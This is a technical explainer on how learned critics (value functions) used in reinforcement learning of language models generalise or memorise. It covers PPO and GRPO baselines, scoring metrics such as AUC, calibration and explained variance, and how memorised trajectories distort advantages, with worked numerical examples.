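# Generalisation and Memorisation in Learned Critics: New Prompts, Policies and Domains

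## What a critic predicts and what it would mean for it to generalise

In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts at a task, receives a score for each, and changes to score better. A critic, also called a value function or value estimator, is a second model that predicts the score before it arrives. For a language model learning mathematics, the critic estimates the chance that the model will get a given problem right. Training algorithms use this prediction to judge whether an attempt went better or worse than expected. *V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also uses it to decide how many attempts to make at each training problem and which of several models should answer a query.

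All of these uses need predictions that hold outside the critic's training data. A critic can do well on familiar data by memorising results, so its scores on that data alone can't show whether it has learned to judge difficulty.

### Policies, rewards and values

The policy, written π, is the model that acts. In most recent work it is a language model, which receives a prompt (such as a maths problem) and writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A complete response with its reward is a trajectory, or rollout. The prompt together with the response written so far is a prefix, which corresponds to the state, s, in older reinforcement learning. The reward usually comes only at the end, and is 1 if an automatic checker accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise.

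The textbook definition, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives, is that the value of a state is the expected sum of the rewards still to come. With a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end, the sum has one term and the value becomes a probability:

V^π(s) = Pr(R = 1 | s, π)

Here R is the final reward, and V^π(s) is the chance that the policy π, continuing from s, ends up with a correct answer. The superscript is needed because a state's value is defined only for a given policy.

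If a policy solves a problem in 3 of 10 attempts, the estimate of its value at the prompt is 0.3. With only ten attempts, the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.6, but the examples below treat 0.3 as exact. Each attempt earns either 0 or 1, and the critic has to learn the average from these individual outcomes.

### Why training needs a baseline

The simplest training rule raises the probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward. This works on average, but it is noisy. On a problem that the policy solves nine times in ten, almost every response gets a full-strength push, although one more success there carries little information. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b(s), the reward one expected anyway, and to train on what remains, which is the advantage:

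A = R − b(s)

With a baseline of 0.3, each correct attempt at the running problem has an advantage of +0.7 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.3. Three of the ten attempts are correct, so the advantages sum to zero, and the update moves probability from the failures to the successes. On the easy problem, with a baseline of 0.9, a success has an advantage of +0.1 and the rare failure has an advantage of −0.9.

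Subtracting a baseline does not change the direction of the update on average. Lambert explains that the expectation of b(s)∇log π(a|s) over the policy's own actions a is zero for any baseline that depends only on the state. The probabilities of all possible responses must sum to one, so subtracting the same amount from every response's reward has no net effect on the average update. A bad baseline therefore makes the update noisier but does not bias it. This holds for the plain form above. Some variants replace part of the final reward with the critic's later predictions, and in those the critic's errors can also bias the update.

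A learned critic is not always a better baseline than a plain average of the rewards in a batch. *EVPO* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two, and in its analysis the critic gives less noisy advantages only when the variance of its errors is smaller than the variance of the true values across states.

### PPO and GRPO

Two algorithms dominate the training of reasoning models, and for present purposes they differ in where the baseline comes from.

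Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), introduced in 2017, trains a critic alongside the policy. The critic predicts returns, and is typically another copy of the language model with its word-predicting output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. *T1* (2026), a training run for agents that work in a computer terminal, uses a separate critic as large as the policy. After each batch of rollouts, PPO adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the returns, and adjusts the policy using the advantages. A clipping rule removes the incentive to push the policy far from the version that generated the batch.

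Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, has no critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. It subtracts this baseline from each response's reward and usually divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For the ten attempts above, the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.46, so every token in a correct response gets an advantage of roughly +1.5 and every token in a wrong one gets about −0.65.

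Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, count four large models in a standard PPO set-up: the policy, the critic, a reward model and a frozen reference copy of the policy. Training the policy and the critic requires memory for gradients and optimiser state as well as weights. By their accounting, GRPO removes only the critic, which saves its memory and its forward and backward passes over every token. Both algorithms still generate each rollout token by token.

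GRPO instead needs several rollouts per prompt. The group mean is less accurate when the group is small, and when all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing. This happens often on hard problems. If a policy solves a problem once in twenty attempts, all the attempts in a group of eight will fail about two times in three. PPO has no minimum group size, and *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports some experiments with a single response per prompt.

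Practitioners have nonetheless moved towards GRPO and its relatives. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the difficulty and expense of training an accurate critic at the scale of a language model. It also argues that the move has a drawback, because a group mean does not show where in a response things went right or wrong.

### Value at the prompt and value at a prefix

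Suppose four of the ten attempts begin with a substitution and three of those succeed, while the other six begin by expanding the expression and all fail. The value at the prompt is still 0.3, but it rises to 0.75 once the policy has committed to the substitution and falls to 0 once it has started expanding. The average of these two values, weighted by how often each start occurs, is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.3.

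With a perfect critic, the choice to expand in an attempt that expands and fails gets an advantage of 0 − 0.3 = −0.3, and every later token gets 0 because the attempt was already lost. In the attempt that substitutes and then slips, the tokens between the substitution and the slip get −0.75, and those after the slip get about 0. GRPO would give every token in both attempts the same negative advantage.

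Values in real responses can change even more sharply than this. Wang and colleagues describe a trigonometry solution in which the policy, after a correct step, writes that x = 0 is the only solution. They had the policy continue many times from just before and just after that sentence. The success rate was 0.992 lower after it, whereas the PPO critic predicted a rise of 0.036.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* that the common set-up gives every prefix of a response the same training target, the response's final reward, even though the prefixes' true values differ. A long prefix almost never recurs, so the critic trains on only one outcome for it, a 0 or a 1, and can learn to predict a value such as 0.75 only by drawing on similar prefixes. Predicting values within a response therefore requires generalisation even when the problem is not new.

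Some critics, such as the model in *V0*, predict only at the prompt, which Zhang and colleagues call state zero. Good results there are evidence of how well a critic judges problems, but they don't establish how well it would assess a solution as it is being written.

### Critics and reward models

Critics, reward models and verifiers all output a number about a piece of text, so they are easy to confuse. A verifier checks a finished answer, for instance against a known solution, and a reward model is a learned substitute for such a check. Both take the prompt and the response as inputs. It does not matter which model wrote the response, because a correct answer from a weak model is as correct as one from a strong model.

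A prompt's value, by contrast, depends on the policy. If a stronger policy solves the running problem in 9 of 10 attempts, the same prompt has a value of 0.9. Lambert compares critics with outcome reward models, which predict at each token whether the answer will turn out correct and can have almost the same architecture as a critic. They differ in where their targets come from. The outcome reward model learns from a fixed set of labelled answers, while the critic's targets typically come from rollouts of the current policy and shift as that policy changes. For the same reason, Besta and colleagues list the reward model as frozen during training and the critic as trainable.

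An experiment by Shan and colleagues suggests how much this matters. They asked GPT-5 to estimate how likely a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B-Base, was to finish partly written solutions correctly. Large models judge finished answers well, but here GPT-5's mean squared error was 0.164. Telling it the smaller model's size and average success rate reduced the error to 0.129. A critic trained on the smaller model's actual results reached 0.051 with the same information. Knowing something about the policy helped, but size and average success rate describe it only roughly, and most of the improvement came with training.

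### A target that moves

A coupled critic, such as the standard PPO critic, stores what it has learned about the policy in its weights. The correct predictions change as the policy trains. If the policy's success rate on the running problem rises from 3 in 10 to 5 in 10, a critic that still outputs 0.3 is no longer accurate. PPO therefore has to keep retraining the critic, and Zhang and colleagues call the resulting dependence a coupling dilemma. Their alternative, which *V0.5* (2026) develops further, is to give the critic a record of the policy's past results as an input.

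A critic that is retrained still needs to generalise. In *T1*, the critic trains first at each step, but the advantages use the values it produced before that update. Those values are therefore predictions about new responses, from a version of the policy whose results the critic has not yet trained on. The prompts are also new during the first pass through the training problems, but on later passes the critic can use what it stored about them during the first.

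### Three ways for data to be new

"New data" can mean several things for a critic, and a result on one of them says little about the others.

| Axis | What changes | What stays fixed | In the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts | The problem | The policy, the subject and the level of difficulty | Another algebra problem of the same kind, same policy |
| Other policies | The policy | The problem | The same problem, attempted by a later checkpoint or a larger model |
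| Other domains or difficulty | The subject or the level | The policy | An olympiad problem or a chemistry question, same policy |

A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved at one point in training. It counts as a separate policy because its chances of success differ from those of the copies before and after it. Zhang and colleagues name all three axes as goals for their critic. Shan and colleagues test along the last axis by taking critics of a single policy, trained on one problem set, and applying them to an easier set of maths problems, a harder competition and science questions.

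The axes are hard to separate in practice. A harder or different domain also brings new prompts, so a drop in accuracy there might come from the change of domain or only from the loss of familiar problems. Telling which requires the critic's accuracy on unseen problems from the original domain. If a tester changes the policy but keeps the old prompts, whatever the critic has memorised about those prompts still helps, so it could appear to generalise across policies without being able to judge new problems.

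### What counts as memorisation

Here, a critic has memorised to the extent that its output is correct on data it has seen but not on comparable unseen data. To be comparable, the unseen problems should be about as hard as the seen ones, and the policy should be the same. Otherwise, a drop in accuracy may reflect a harder test rather than memorisation.

*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) makes a related distinction for language models in general, between generalisation and the unintended memorisation of a particular training sample. A model that completes a sum correctly may have stored that sum, or it may be able to add. Its definition is meant to apply to one sample and one finished model. The behavioural definition above requires a set of unseen cases, because a single output of 0.3 for the running problem looks the same whether the critic stored it or inferred it.

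A critic can store things at different levels, and they fail in different places.

A critic can memorise the outcome of a trajectory. In the earlier example of the attempt that substitutes and then slips, the wording becomes unique a few words after the substitution, so a critic that has memorised the attempt can output 0 from there on. This fits the training target perfectly but is badly wrong as a value, since the policy would still succeed from that point about three times in four. Fresh attempts at the same problem are enough to reveal the memorisation, because their wording doesn't match any attempt the critic has memorised.

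Storing a prompt's usual result is harder to detect. The critic outputs 0.3 whenever the running problem appears, regardless of what it would have predicted on first reading it. Testing the critic on new attempts does not reveal this, and neither does testing it on a slightly later policy checkpoint, for which 0.3 may still be nearly right. Zhang and colleagues compare against the purest form of this strategy, a predictor that repeats each problem's result from the previous pass through the data. This predictor does not read the problem, and it cannot make a prediction for a problem that has no earlier result.

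Then there is the policy's average success. If the policy solves 40% of all problems, a critic can output 0.4 for everything. On the running problem it would be off by only 0.1, and it would do about as well on prompts it had never seen, so withholding prompts does not catch it. What gives it away is that it cannot tell an easy problem from a hard one. Zhang and colleagues show where the temptation comes from. Let Y be the result of an attempt, X the prompt and C the record of the policy's past results. The information that X and C together carry about Y splits into two parts:

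I(Y; X, C) = I(Y; C) + I(Y; X | C)

The term I(Y; C) is the information available from the record without the prompt, which they call the context shortcut. Whenever policies differ in average ability, a critic can lower its training loss by using this information alone. This is not really memorisation by the definition above, since an average read from the record carries over well to new prompts and policies. A coupled critic instead stores the average in its weights, where it goes out of date as the policy improves.

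## How a critic's predictions are scored

A single attempt ends in success or failure, so it can't show whether a prediction of 0.3 was right. A tester has to estimate the true value separately and compare the prediction with that estimate. The estimate is noisy, and different ways of comparing them expose different faults in the critic.

### Reference values and their noise

To estimate a value, a tester fixes the policy and the prompt or prefix, lets the policy continue from there K times, and takes the share of continuations that succeed. This share is the reference value. If the true success rate is V, the reference value is right on average and has a variance of

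V(1 − V) / K

The variance is largest at V = 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1, where every continuation ends the same way. Zhang and colleagues use ten rollouts for each prompt and policy, so at a true rate of 0.5 the variance is 0.25/10 = 0.025 and the typical error is about 0.16.

Other testers sample more continuations. Shan and colleagues use 16 for each prefix, and Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, use 20. *VinePPO* (2024), which replaces PPO's critic with fresh continuations from each step of a solution, computes its reference values from 256, which lowers the variance of the estimate to about 0.001 when the true success rate is 0.5. Li and colleagues start with 128 and add 64 at a time until the 95% confidence interval is within ±0.04 or they reach 256. With 128 continuations, the interval is that narrow only for success rates below about 5% or above about 95%,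 so the extra samples go to prefixes with less certain outcomes.

The noise in the reference value ends up in the critic's score. For a prediction v and a reference value r̄ from fresh rollouts, the expected squared difference is

E[(v − r̄)²] = (v − V)² + V(1 − V)/K

The term (v − V)² is the critic's real error, and the rest is noise that does not depend on the critic's prediction. With ten rollouts and a true rate of 0.5, even a critic that outputs exactly 0.5 has an expected squared error of 0.025, and no critic can do better on average. A tester can correct for this by subtracting r̄(1 − r̄)/(K − 1), which is an unbiased estimate of the noise term.

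This assumes that the critic has not trained on the reference rollouts. If it had memorised the mean of those ten rollouts, its measured error would be 0, although its real error would still average 0.025. A score clearly below the noise level therefore suggests that the reference rollouts have leaked into the training data.

The same formula shows how accurate a critic must be to be worth using as a baseline. *V0.5* contrasts the mean of a few rollouts, which is unbiased but noisy, with a learned prediction, which is steady but can be systematically wrong. On a prompt with a true rate of 0.5, a critic beats the mean of ten rollouts only if its squared error against that rate is below 0.025.

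Noise also affects scores that sort prompts into solved and failed. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at a reference value of 0.5. A prompt with a true success rate of 0.6 has about a 17% chance of fewer than five successes in ten attempts, in which case it would be labelled as failed and even a perfect critic would lose points on it.

### Three scores on one small example

Zhang and colleagues score critics in three ways. The table below uses invented numbers for four prompts and two checkpoints of one policy, with the reference values assumed to be exact.

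| Prompt | Early checkpoint: reference | Early checkpoint: critic | Late checkpoint: reference | Late checkpoint: critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Within-policy AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that, for one fixed policy, the critic ranks a prompt the policy solves above one it fails. Ties count as half. The early checkpoint solves prompts 1 and 2 and fails prompts 3 and 4, which makes four pairs of a solved and a failed prompt. The critic ranks three of them correctly but puts prompt 3 above prompt 2, so its AUC is 0.75. The late checkpoint solves prompts 1 and 3, and the critic ranks all four pairs correctly, for an AUC of 1 and an average of 0.875 across the two checkpoints.

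Cross-checkpoint accuracy compares two checkpoints on the same prompt. It is the share of prompts for which the critic correctly predicts which checkpoint does better. The late checkpoint does better on prompts 1, 3 and 4 and worse on prompt 2. The critic predicts that the late checkpoint will do better on all four, so its accuracy is 0.75.

Calibration error is the mean squared difference between prediction and reference value. The eight squared differences add up to 0.19, so the mean is about 0.024. Forecasters usually use "calibration" more narrowly, to mean that about 30% of the cases they call 30% likely come true. A forecaster can pass that test by always predicting the overall average, but the squared error also penalises failing to separate easy prompts from hard ones.

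Three very simple critics help in interpreting these numbers. The first uses only each checkpoint's average success, so it predicts 0.4 for every prompt at the early checkpoint and 0.6 at the late one. The second uses only each prompt's average over the two checkpoints, so it predicts 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 for the four prompts at both checkpoints. The third combines both averages by taking the prompt's average and subtracting 0.1 at the early checkpoint or adding 0.1 at the late one.

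| Critic | Within-policy AUC | Cross-checkpoint accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The critic in the table above | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.024 |
| Policy's average only | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.100 |
| Prompt's average only | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.030 |
| Both averages combined | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.020 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.110 |

The critic that uses only the policy's strength gives every prompt the same score at a given checkpoint. Every pair of prompts is therefore a tie and its AUC is 0.5, yet it compares checkpoints as well as the original critic does. The critic that uses only difficulty ranks prompts well, but its prediction for a prompt never changes, so it does no better than chance at telling which checkpoint is better.

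AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. A critic could halve every prediction for a policy and keep the same AUC, although the halved numbers would make poor baselines. The cut-off also discards detail. At the late checkpoint, the critic could swap its predictions for prompts 1 and 3 without changing the AUC, because both count as solved. The tester also has to compute the AUC separately for each policy. If the late checkpoint solved three of the four prompts and the early one solved only one, pooling all eight cases would give the strength-only critic, which never reads a prompt, an AUC of 0.75.

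Cross-checkpoint accuracy doesn't account for the size of a difference. If a policy improves steadily during training, a critic that always favours the later checkpoint will score well. Noise is also a serious problem. If two checkpoints have true rates of 0.5 and 0.6 on a prompt, and the tester samples ten rollouts from each, about 30% of the comparisons that don't end in a tie will rank the checkpoints in the wrong order.

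Calibration error is a single number, so it doesn't show what a critic fails to capture. The difficulty-only critic scores 0.030, close to the original critic's 0.024, even though its predictions can't reflect any change in the policy.

A critic could do well on all three scores through memorisation. The critic that combines the two averages does at least as well as the original critic on every score, and it could take those averages from a stored list of past success rates.

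### The information behind the scores

Zhang and colleagues explain the contrast between AUC and cross-checkpoint accuracy with the decomposition given earlier, I(Y; X, C) = I(Y; C) + I(Y; X | C). Mutual information, I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. I(Y; C) is how much the policy's record alone reduces uncertainty about the result, and I(Y; X | C) is how much further the prompt reduces it once the record is known.

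In the example, assume the record is good enough to identify the checkpoint. For a prompt and checkpoint picked at random, the chance of success is 50%, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Knowing the checkpoint changes the chance to 40% or 60% and leaves 0.97 bits. Knowing the prompt as well leaves 0.60 bits on average. The checkpoint therefore provides 0.03 bits, which is I(Y; C), and the prompt adds 0.37 bits, which is I(Y; X | C), for a total of 0.40 bits.

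The strength-only critic has only the 0.03 bits, which is very little because the two checkpoints are similar in ability. If their averages were 10% and 90%, the record alone would supply 0.53 bits.

Zhang and colleagues prove that balancing the training data between successes and failures does not remove this shortcut. The proof uses the shape of the entropy curve, which is highest at 50% and bends downwards on both sides, so the average entropy at 40% and 60% is lower than the entropy at 50%. They also argue that the critic will tend to learn the shortcut early in training, because it is much simpler than judging problems.

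They label I(Y; X | C) "causal reasoning" and attribute any AUC above 0.5 to it. An AUC above 0.5 does require predictions that vary with the prompt in the right direction, but the label promises more than that. The difficulty-only critic has an AUC of 0.875 with no knowledge of the policy, and it could have memorised the difficulties. Splitting the same total the other way shows what it lacks:

I(Y; X, C) = I(Y; X) + I(Y; C | X)

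In the example, the prompt alone supplies 0.27 bits, and knowing the policy adds another 0.13. Zhang and colleagues use the term I(Y; C | X) to describe the limits of a reward model that scores prompts without information about the policy. Such a model can learn that a problem is hard, but not whether the policy attempting it is weak or strong.

### Checking the errors for patterns

If a critic makes full use of policy strength and prompt difficulty, its errors should not vary systematically with either. Zhang and colleagues test this with two rank correlations, which measure how consistently one quantity rises or falls with another. They correlate the critic's errors (prediction minus result) with the policy's average success, and separately with the average success on the prompt across all the policies that attempted it.

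A negative correlation with policy strength means that the critic tends to be too generous to weak policies and too harsh on strong ones. In the example, the critic that always answers 0.5 has this fault, and it is also too generous on hard prompts and too harsh on easy ones. The difficulty-only critic has a negative correlation with strength and none with difficulty, while the strength-only critic shows the reverse. A zero correlation with policy strength therefore can't show that a critic has avoided the shortcut, because a critic that relies only on policy strength also gets exactly zero.

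Zhang and colleagues tracked both correlations during training. *V0* passes its inputs to TabPFN, an existing model that makes predictions from tables. When they fine-tuned TabPFN too, the correlations stayed away from zero, which they interpret as overfitting. When they kept TabPFN frozen, both correlations moved towards zero. They conclude that the remaining errors are irreducible random noise and that the model has learned robust causal reasoning.

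Two zero correlations are good evidence that the critic doesn't consistently favour weak or strong policies, or hard or easy prompts, on the data tested, but they don't establish that its errors are random. The critic that combines the two averages has exactly zero for both correlations, yet it is off by 0.2 in half the cells of the table. Its predictions for prompt 2 are too low at the early checkpoint and too high at the late one, and for prompt 3 it is the reverse. These errors occur because the policy got worse at one problem while getting much better at another, which no combination of averages can represent.

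A rank correlation can also miss errors that don't steadily increase or decrease, such as predictions that are too high for both the easiest and the hardest prompts. If a critic has memorised every test result, there are no errors to correlate.

### Comparison with a constant prediction

Always predicting 0.5 requires no knowledge, and its squared error is at most 0.25 because true values lie between 0 and 1. The same limit holds against noisy reference values, which also lie between 0 and 1. A critic with a mean squared error above 0.25 therefore does worse than one that always predicts 0.5.

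Some critics do have errors above 0.25. Shan and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B-Base, which had not been trained as a critic, to estimate how often it would complete partial solutions correctly. Its error was 0.308, or 0.299 when the prompt included its size and average success rate. In Zhang and colleagues' test on unseen prompts, the coupled critic's error also exceeds 0.25 for all three models.

An error below 0.25 is only a minimum requirement. A better constant is the average of the reference values, whose squared error equals their variance. One can then express a critic's skill as

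skill = 1 − (critic's squared error) / (variance of the reference values)

The variance in the example is 0.11, so the original critic has a skill of about 0.78 and the strength-only critic about 0.09. Raw errors aren't directly comparable across test sets, because the variance differs from set to set and is small where a policy almost never succeeds.

Explained variance, a common diagnostic during training, is closely related to this. *T1* defines it as

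EV = 1 − Var(R − v) / Var(R)

where R is the return obtained and v is the critic's prediction. It is 0 for any constant prediction and negative if subtracting the critic's output makes the advantages noisier. In *T1*, a critic with no prior training started at −33.6, which means that its errors had almost 35 times the variance of the returns. A critic that had first trained for one pass over a separate set of tasks never went negative, and levelled off between 0.71 and 0.86.

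Explained variance ignores any constant offset because its formula uses the variance of the errors, so a critic that is 0.2 too high everywhere scores the same as one that is exactly right. The highest possible score also depends on the data. If each return is a single result of 0 or 1, even perfect predictions can't explain the random variation between attempts. For predictions made at the prompt in the example, the returns have a variance of 0.25 and the true values account for 0.11 of it, so a perfect critic would score only 0.44.

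High explained variance does not guarantee a useful critic. In preliminary *T1* runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, a higher critic learning rate made explained variance turn positive at step 30 instead of step 50, but the policy's reward stayed flat. The critics in *VinePPO* reached an explained variance of 0.7 to 0.9, which the paper takes as a sign of good training. But when one of them had to choose the best of five possible next steps from the same point in a solution, its accuracy was close to chance for most of training.

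### Scores within a response

The two results are compatible because much of the variation in returns can come from differences between problems and between whole responses. A critic can explain that variation without following how a response develops. To separate these two abilities, Li and colleagues split the squared error for each response into the error in its average predicted value and the error in how the predictions vary around that average.

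In the earlier attempt that substitutes and then slips, the true values at four points might be 0.3, 0.75, 0.75 and 0. A critic that outputs their average, 0.45, at all four points has an average error of zero, but its mean squared error is about 0.10, all of it from missing how the value changes within the response.

A score for whole responses cannot detect whether a critic's predictions vary within a response. Li and colleagues compute an AUC from each response's average prediction and its final result. As their PPO critic trained, this AUC rose, which means the critic got better at separating successful responses from failed ones. Over the same period, the share of the variation in its predictions that lay within responses fell.

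Top-1 ranking tests the missing ability directly. The tester samples several candidate continuations, estimates a reference value for each from fresh rollouts, and counts how often the candidate the critic scores highest also has the highest reference value. Shan and colleagues did this for 1,024 problems with up to eight candidates each, using 32 rollouts per candidate. They compared a standard critic, which outputs a number directly, with one that writes out its reasoning before giving an estimate.

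| Candidates | Chance | Standard critic | Critic that reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.604 | 0.711 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.388 | 0.492 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.204 | 0.332 |

Chance accuracy falls as the number of candidates grows, so an accuracy of 0.332 among eight candidates is a larger multiple of chance than 0.711 between two. The measure counts every wrong choice equally, even one almost as good as the best. When candidates are close in value, noise in the references can determine which counts as best, and this limits even a perfect critic's score.

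*VinePPO* uses another measure, the share of predictions within 0.05 of the reference value. Its PPO critic gradually improved to 65%, while estimates from fresh continuations (nine by default) reached 70–90%. Nine continuations can't give an estimate within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5, because the nearest possible results are 4/9 and 5/9. The high percentages therefore suggest that most of the tested steps had values near 0 or 1, where a small error is much easier to achieve.

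GRPO's baseline, which gives every prefix the average result on the same problem, is a more demanding comparison for predictions within a response than a single constant. Chen and colleagues compared this baseline with a PPO critic on about 1,000 maths problems and 5,000 prefixes, using mean absolute error. The average of 40 rollouts had an error of 0.164. The critic, in the better of two training settings, had an error of 0.161 on data it had not seen and 0.152 on data it had trained on. Part of each figure is noise, because each reference value is estimated from 20 continuations and is off by about 0.09 on average when the true rate is 0.5. Even so, reading the partial solution made the critic barely more accurate than the problem's average, and having trained on the same data helped only slightly.

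## How critics memorise training trajectories

### One result, many training examples

Because PPO usually gives every prefix of a response the same target, a correct solution of 1,000 tokens becomes 1,000 training examples with the target 1. The PPO runs in *VinePPO* use batches of 512 responses of up to 1,024 tokens, so the critic can train on half a million prefixes whose targets come from only 512 separate results.

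The critic minimises squared error, so its best output for any input is the mean of the targets paired with that input. Wang and colleagues show that, with unlimited data from a fixed policy, this mean is the true value. With limited data, the mean's accuracy depends on how often the input recurs, and long prefixes almost never recur. If the policy gives each token it samples a probability of about 0.9, a second response has a 0.5% chance of repeating the first 50 tokens and a 0.003% chance of repeating the first 100. For a prefix that occurs once, the output with the lowest loss is its single target.

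The critic can therefore reach zero loss on these prefixes without evaluating the mathematics. It only has to distinguish this response from the others and reproduce its reward, and one unusual phrase may be enough to identify the response. Copying the reward to every token probably makes this easier. Li and colleagues found that neighbouring prefixes have similar internal representations in the critic and push its weights in similar directions, so fitting the reward at one token largely fits it at the next.

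Repeated passes over the data give the critic more chances to memorise, and what repeats affects what it memorises. PPO in *VinePPO* goes over each batch twice, so the critic sees each response twice, which favours memorising single responses. Training also goes through the set of problems about eight times, with eight new responses per problem each time. The critic therefore sees each prompt with about 64 different responses, which favours memorising how often the policy solves each problem.

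Small training sets add to the risk. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) gives the critic information that the policy doesn't get, such as a reference answer or a grading rubric. This helps on some tasks, but the paper reports that overfitting can cancel the gain when data are scarce. A reference answer gives the critic the result a correct solution should reach, but it also identifies which problem is being solved.

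### A perfect fit that leaves nothing to learn from

Suppose a policy makes two attempts at a problem. After the opening sentences, both attempts have a true value of 0.5. One then succeeds and the other fails. The table compares a critic that has memorised the two results with a critic that outputs the true value.

| | Memorised results | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction on the attempt that succeeds | 1 | 0.5 |
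| Prediction on the attempt that fails | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean squared error against the returns | 0 | 0.25 |
| Mean squared error against the true value | 0.25 | 0 |
| Explained variance of the returns | 1 | 0 |
| Advantages | 0 and 0 | +0.5 and −0.5 |

The memorising critic fits the training returns perfectly, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from either attempt. Measured against the true value, this critic is as inaccurate as one that always outputs 0. The correct critic matches the true value exactly, but looks useless when scored on the training returns.

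Partial memorisation is harder to spot. If the critic has moved halfway from 0.5 towards each result, it outputs 0.75 and 0.25. Its explained variance is 0.75, which would normally look like healthy training, even though the critic has no information about which attempt was more promising. The advantages are half as large as they should be.

Memorising the results of single responses can inflate explained variance only if the tester computes it on returns that the critic has already trained on. *VinePPO* computes it against reference values from fresh continuations, so this kind of memorisation can't have inflated the 0.7 to 0.9 it reports. Memorised averages for whole problems could still have inflated those figures.

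Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) described the zero-advantage case in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, before language models were trained this way. Their method adds the reward at each step to the change in predicted value between that step and the next, then builds the advantage from these sums. If an overfitted critic accounts for each reward exactly, each sum is zero, and so is the estimated policy gradient. They therefore updated the policy with the old critic before training the critic on the new data. *T1* trains the critic first but avoids the same problem by computing the advantages from predictions the critic made before that training.

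### Why a baseline must not depend on the result it judges

A baseline that depends only on the state leaves the average update unchanged. This is no longer guaranteed once the critic has trained on the response it is evaluating, even if its only input is the prefix.

Let s be a prefix that occurs once, a the next token, R the final reward, and g(a) = ∇log π(a|s) the direction that makes the token more likely. The average update is E[g(a)(R − b)], and its baseline term, E[g(a)·b], is zero if b is fixed before the policy chooses a. But a critic that has trained on this response has moved towards R, which depends on a. If it has moved a fraction m of the way from the true value V, then

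b = V + m(R − V)

E[g(a)·b] = m·E[g(a)·R]

E[g(a)(R − b)] = (1 − m)·E[g(a)·R]

With m = 1, the average update is zero. With m = 0.5, it is half the correct size but still points in the right direction.

As *VinePPO* notes, GRPO has a mild form of this bias because each response's reward counts towards its own baseline. In a group of eight, a response contributes one eighth of the mean, so m = 1/8 and the average update is 12.5% too small before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A related method, RLOO, removes the bias by averaging only the other responses in the group.

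A learned critic can do more harm, because it may fit some responses better than others. The usual loss averages over tokens, so a long response has more weight than a short one. In the running example, the policy substitutes with probability 0.4 (value 0.75) or expands with probability 0.6 (value 0). Suppose it makes this choice at a prefix that occurs once. If θ is the log-odds of substituting, g is +0.6 for substituting and −0.4 for expanding, and with a baseline of 0.3 the average update to θ is

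0.4 × 0.6 × (0.75 − 0.3) + 0.6 × (−0.4) × (0 − 0.3) = +0.18

Now suppose the attempts that substitute and then slip are short and the only ones the critic has not memorised. They make up a tenth of all attempts and have an advantage of −0.3, while every other advantage is zero. The average update becomes 0.1 × 0.6 × (−0.3) = −0.018, which makes the policy less likely to choose the only approach that works. This extreme case shows that uneven memorisation can reverse an update as well as weaken it.

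Computing the advantages before the critic trains on the batch removes this bias, but not every effect of memorisation. Suppose the critic has memorised a success from an earlier batch and outputs 1 on a new response with a similar opening and a true value of 0.5. The new response gets an advantage of 0 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. The average update is still correct, because the critic made its prediction without seeing the new result, but the mean squared advantage is 0.5 instead of 0.25. Memorising the average for the whole problem is less harmful, because that average is a good baseline for the problem until the policy changes. Training can therefore go well even if the critic cannot judge a new problem.

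### Evidence from video games

Researchers studied memorisation by critics in video games before they studied it in language models. Much of this work uses Procgen, a set of 16 games that generate each level from a seed number. An agent typically trains on 200 levels and then plays levels from the game's full range.

Raileanu and Fergus (2021) give an example from the game Ninja in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. Two levels open with equivalent scenes against different backgrounds, and the correct move in both is to go right. A PPO agent finishes one in 24 steps and the other in 50. The only reward comes at the goal and is discounted at each step, so the shorter level has the higher value at the start. Nothing relevant on the first screen indicates the level's length, but the background identifies the level, so a critic can learn to assign a higher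 value to the black background than to the blue one.

The true value rises steadily as the agent nears the goal. Plotted against the step within an episode, the values predicted by an agent trained on 200 levels also rose, almost in a straight line. An agent trained on 10,000 levels did not show this pattern and predicted values less accurately, but it played new levels better. In a separate comparison of six agents trained on 200 to 10,000 levels of the games Plunder and Maze, both the critic's training loss and the score on new levels rose with the number of levels.

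The straight line is good evidence that the critic had learned to recognise levels, because the screen alone does not show how many steps remain. The comparison across agents is weaker evidence. A larger set of levels is harder to fit and also trains the policy better, so loss and score could rise together without one causing the other. The scores also measure how well the policy plays new levels, not how accurate the critic is on them.

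Raileanu and Fergus were mainly concerned with damage to the policy. Agents that learn from images usually share one network between policy and critic, so features that identify a level can influence the agent's moves. Their method, DAAC, gives the critic its own network and trains the policy network to predict advantages instead of values. The critic in DAAC still tracks the episode step, so the method protects the policy from the critic's memorisation but doesn't prevent it. Many PPO critics for language models, including the one in *T1*, are already separate networks, so the remaining question is how well the critic itself generalises.

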